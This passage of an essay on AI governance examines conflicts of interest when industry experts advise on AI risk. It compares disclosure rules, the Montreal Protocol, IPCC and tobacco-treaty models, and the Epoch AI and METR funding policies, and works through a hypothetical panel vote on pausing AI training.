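Disclosure takes the least effort of these rules, and organisations adopt it most often. It relies on readers knowing how far to adjust for a conflict. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they recommended even higher values, perhaps because they felt the listeners had been warned. The listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the exaggeration. The effect may well be smaller for an AI executive advising an institute, who has a reputation to protect, but disclosure does not correct a bias by itself.

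The disclosure note later added to the paper calling for evidence-based AI policy was vague. Casper and colleagues point out that it omitted that one author was Meta's vice-president of AI research and that others had co-founded AI or data companies. A legislator would probably want to know this before reading the paper's warning against hasty regulation.

Many researchers don't disclose their ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people who had received awards or fellowships from Meta, but could find only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company as a funder. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one person can write many papers or none with the money. They found clearer evidence in papers whose authors named an industry funder but declared no competing interests. They think these researchers consider such ties irrelevant.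 Their proposed remedies include asking authors about conflicts several times during publication, keeping a database that journals share, and retracting papers whose authors conceal a conflict.

A complete list of a company's ties to a study can make readers suspicious, but it cannot reveal facts that the company has withheld. Meta's partnership in the study of the 2020 American election was public knowledge, but the reviewers who assessed the results did not know that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these measures to air filters fitted to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution.

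### Ozone, climate and tobacco

International bodies have dealt with the same problem for decades, and they differ widely on how much contact companies should have with the people who write the conclusions.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and the panel's technical committees include engineers from companies that make or use such chemicals. Members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. They disclose their interests and withdraw from work in which they have a serious conflict. The committees aim for consensus but must report minority views. They tell governments which substitutes would work and what these would cost, and the governments decide what to ban and when.

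The engineers were extremely useful because they knew things that an official without factory experience could hardly have known. For example, electronics companies used one of the chemicals to clean circuit boards. Their engineers tested alternatives and found that many boards did not need cleaning if they were soldered differently.

Their interests also helped, because once governments had set dates for ending production, companies that needed the chemicals had a strong reason to look for substitutes. If a manufacturer claimed that no substitute existed, a competitor who sold one could contradict it. Frontier AI companies face no agreed limit, and all of them would lose from a halt, so they have much less reason to correct one another on whether a halt is needed. They might correct one another very well on narrower questions, such as how long a safety test takes.

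The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, a year after a review by the world's science academies criticised it for not having one. Authors and officials disclose their interests on a confidential form, and the IPCC considers whether any current interest could seriously impair the person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. If so, the person normally has to resolve the conflict or give up the role. The IPCC can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict and publicly announces the exception. Neither working for a company nor holding a strong opinion automatically disqualifies anyone. The IPCC tries to balance strong opinions by choosing authors with different views, much as Bero and Grundy would recommend.

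Campaign groups can also create conflicts of interest, as a dispute in the same year showed. A Greenpeace employee was a lead author of a chapter in the IPCC's report on renewable energy, and the chapter assessed a scenario that he had helped to write. The IPCC opened its press release with that scenario's most optimistic figure, that renewable sources could meet almost 80 per cent of the world's energy needs by 2050. Somebody else should have assessed the scenario, even if it was sound. An existential-risk institute would face the same problem if a researcher who had estimated extinction risk wrote the chapter assessing such estimates.

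The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty sets the strictest limits on industry involvement in policy. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The guidelines members adopted in 2008 start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should not give the companies' employees seats on bodies that make health policy, or accept voluntary promises in place of law.

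Under the same guidelines, governments should require tobacco companies to hand over information about their products and activities. A government can therefore get facts from a company without asking for its advice or involving it in decisions. A research institute cannot compel companies to disclose information, so CSER would know less if it refused to talk to AI companies.

| | Montreal Protocol panel | IPCC | Tobacco treaty |
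|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff supply facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, when governments require it |
| Company staff help write conclusions | Yes, subject to recusal | Yes, if any conflict can be managed | No |
| Who decides on policy | Governments | Governments | Governments, shielded from the industry |

Governments can treat the interests of cigarette makers as irreconcilable with public health because smoking kills people even when they use the product as intended. Applying the tobacco model to all of AI requires a similar judgment about AI. People who accept the case for steering AI will find the comparison unfair, while those who think any superintelligence would kill everyone will find it too mild. Choosing a model for the whole field would therefore settle part of the dispute in advance.

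An institute can avoid this by deciding for each question how company employees should take part. If it wants to know how to prevent the theft of a trained model, company engineers can help write the answer, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. If it wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, it can balance its authors, as the IPCC does. If it has to recommend whether companies should be allowed to continue, their employees should give evidence and leave the decision to others.

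### The policies of two AI research bodies

After the dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It still accepts money from AI companies, and OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. The policy would have let the mathematicians make an informed choice in 2024, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from owning the problems. The hidden set of 50 solutions addresses a different part of the conflict by letting Epoch check a company's score without relying on the company's word.

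METR has a stricter policy. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though some have given it free access and computing credits. A company therefore cannot threaten to stop paying for METR's tests, but it can threaten to withdraw access. METR may need access more than money, since it could replace a lost grant with one from a foundation but could not get an unreleased model from anyone else. The agreements that put METR's staff inside Anthropic let METR see much more, but they also increase this dependence.

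Neither policy is clearly better. Epoch can build tests it might not otherwise afford, but its readers have to keep the sponsor in mind. METR's readers can worry less about payment, but they should still ask whether METR would lose its access if it published a harsh report.

### A panel of twelve

Suppose an institute asks a panel of 12 experts whether AI companies should pause the training of new models, and the panel votes 7 to 5 against a pause. The five members with financial ties to AI companies all voted against it. If they had recused themselves, the other seven would have recommended a pause by 5 votes to 2.

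This does not prove that a pause is right, since the five may have voted against it because they knew more. But if they would have voted against it whatever the evidence, the panel could have reached the seven votes needed to recommend a pause only if every other member voted for one. Suppose each of those seven members has a 70 per cent chance of voting for the right answer, independently of the rest. The full panel would then vote against a pause more than 99 per cent of the time when a pause is wrong, but also 92 per cent of the time when it is right (1 − 0.7⁷). Its vote against a pause is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

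When the five do not vote, a majority of the seven is right about 87 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. The gain from recusal is large in this example because the five are assumed never to change their minds in response to evidence. If they sometimes did, the full panel would do better and the gain would be smaller.

Suppose the five also leave the fact-finding. The remaining members no longer hear how the companies test their models, how quickly a company could resume training after a pause, or which safety experiments need a newer model. If this lowers each member's chance of being right from 70 to 55 per cent, the majority is right only 61 per cent of the time, and most of the gain from recusal is lost.

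A single fact can also reverse the result. Suppose two of the five members who favour a pause do so because they expect researchers to use the time to test a new safeguard. A company engineer could tell them that the test requires a model nobody has trained yet. If she is right, the pause would achieve much less than they hope, and the two might change their votes. If they did, the panel would oppose a pause by 4 votes to 3. Without her, the panel would recommend the pause because of a mistake she could have corrected.

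But her statement also suits her employer, so the panel should not take her word for it. It can ask for her evidence in writing, have an outside researcher check whether a smaller existing model would be enough for the test, and then discuss the answer without her in the room. The five can publish a dissent if they still think the others are wrong. The institute should publish both counts, 7 to 5 and 5 to 2, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

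The rule also has to define which ties disqualify a member. Suppose three of the five members who voted for a pause work at institutes that rely on a donor whose fortune is mostly Anthropic shares. Excluding them looks excessive, because they own no shares themselves and voted against the donor's apparent financial interest. But if the donor is a well-known supporter of a pause, as Tallinn is, they also voted for what he wants. If the institute excludes them too, the vote becomes 2 to 2. It should therefore decide which ties count before anyone votes, because afterwards each side will know which definition it needs to win.
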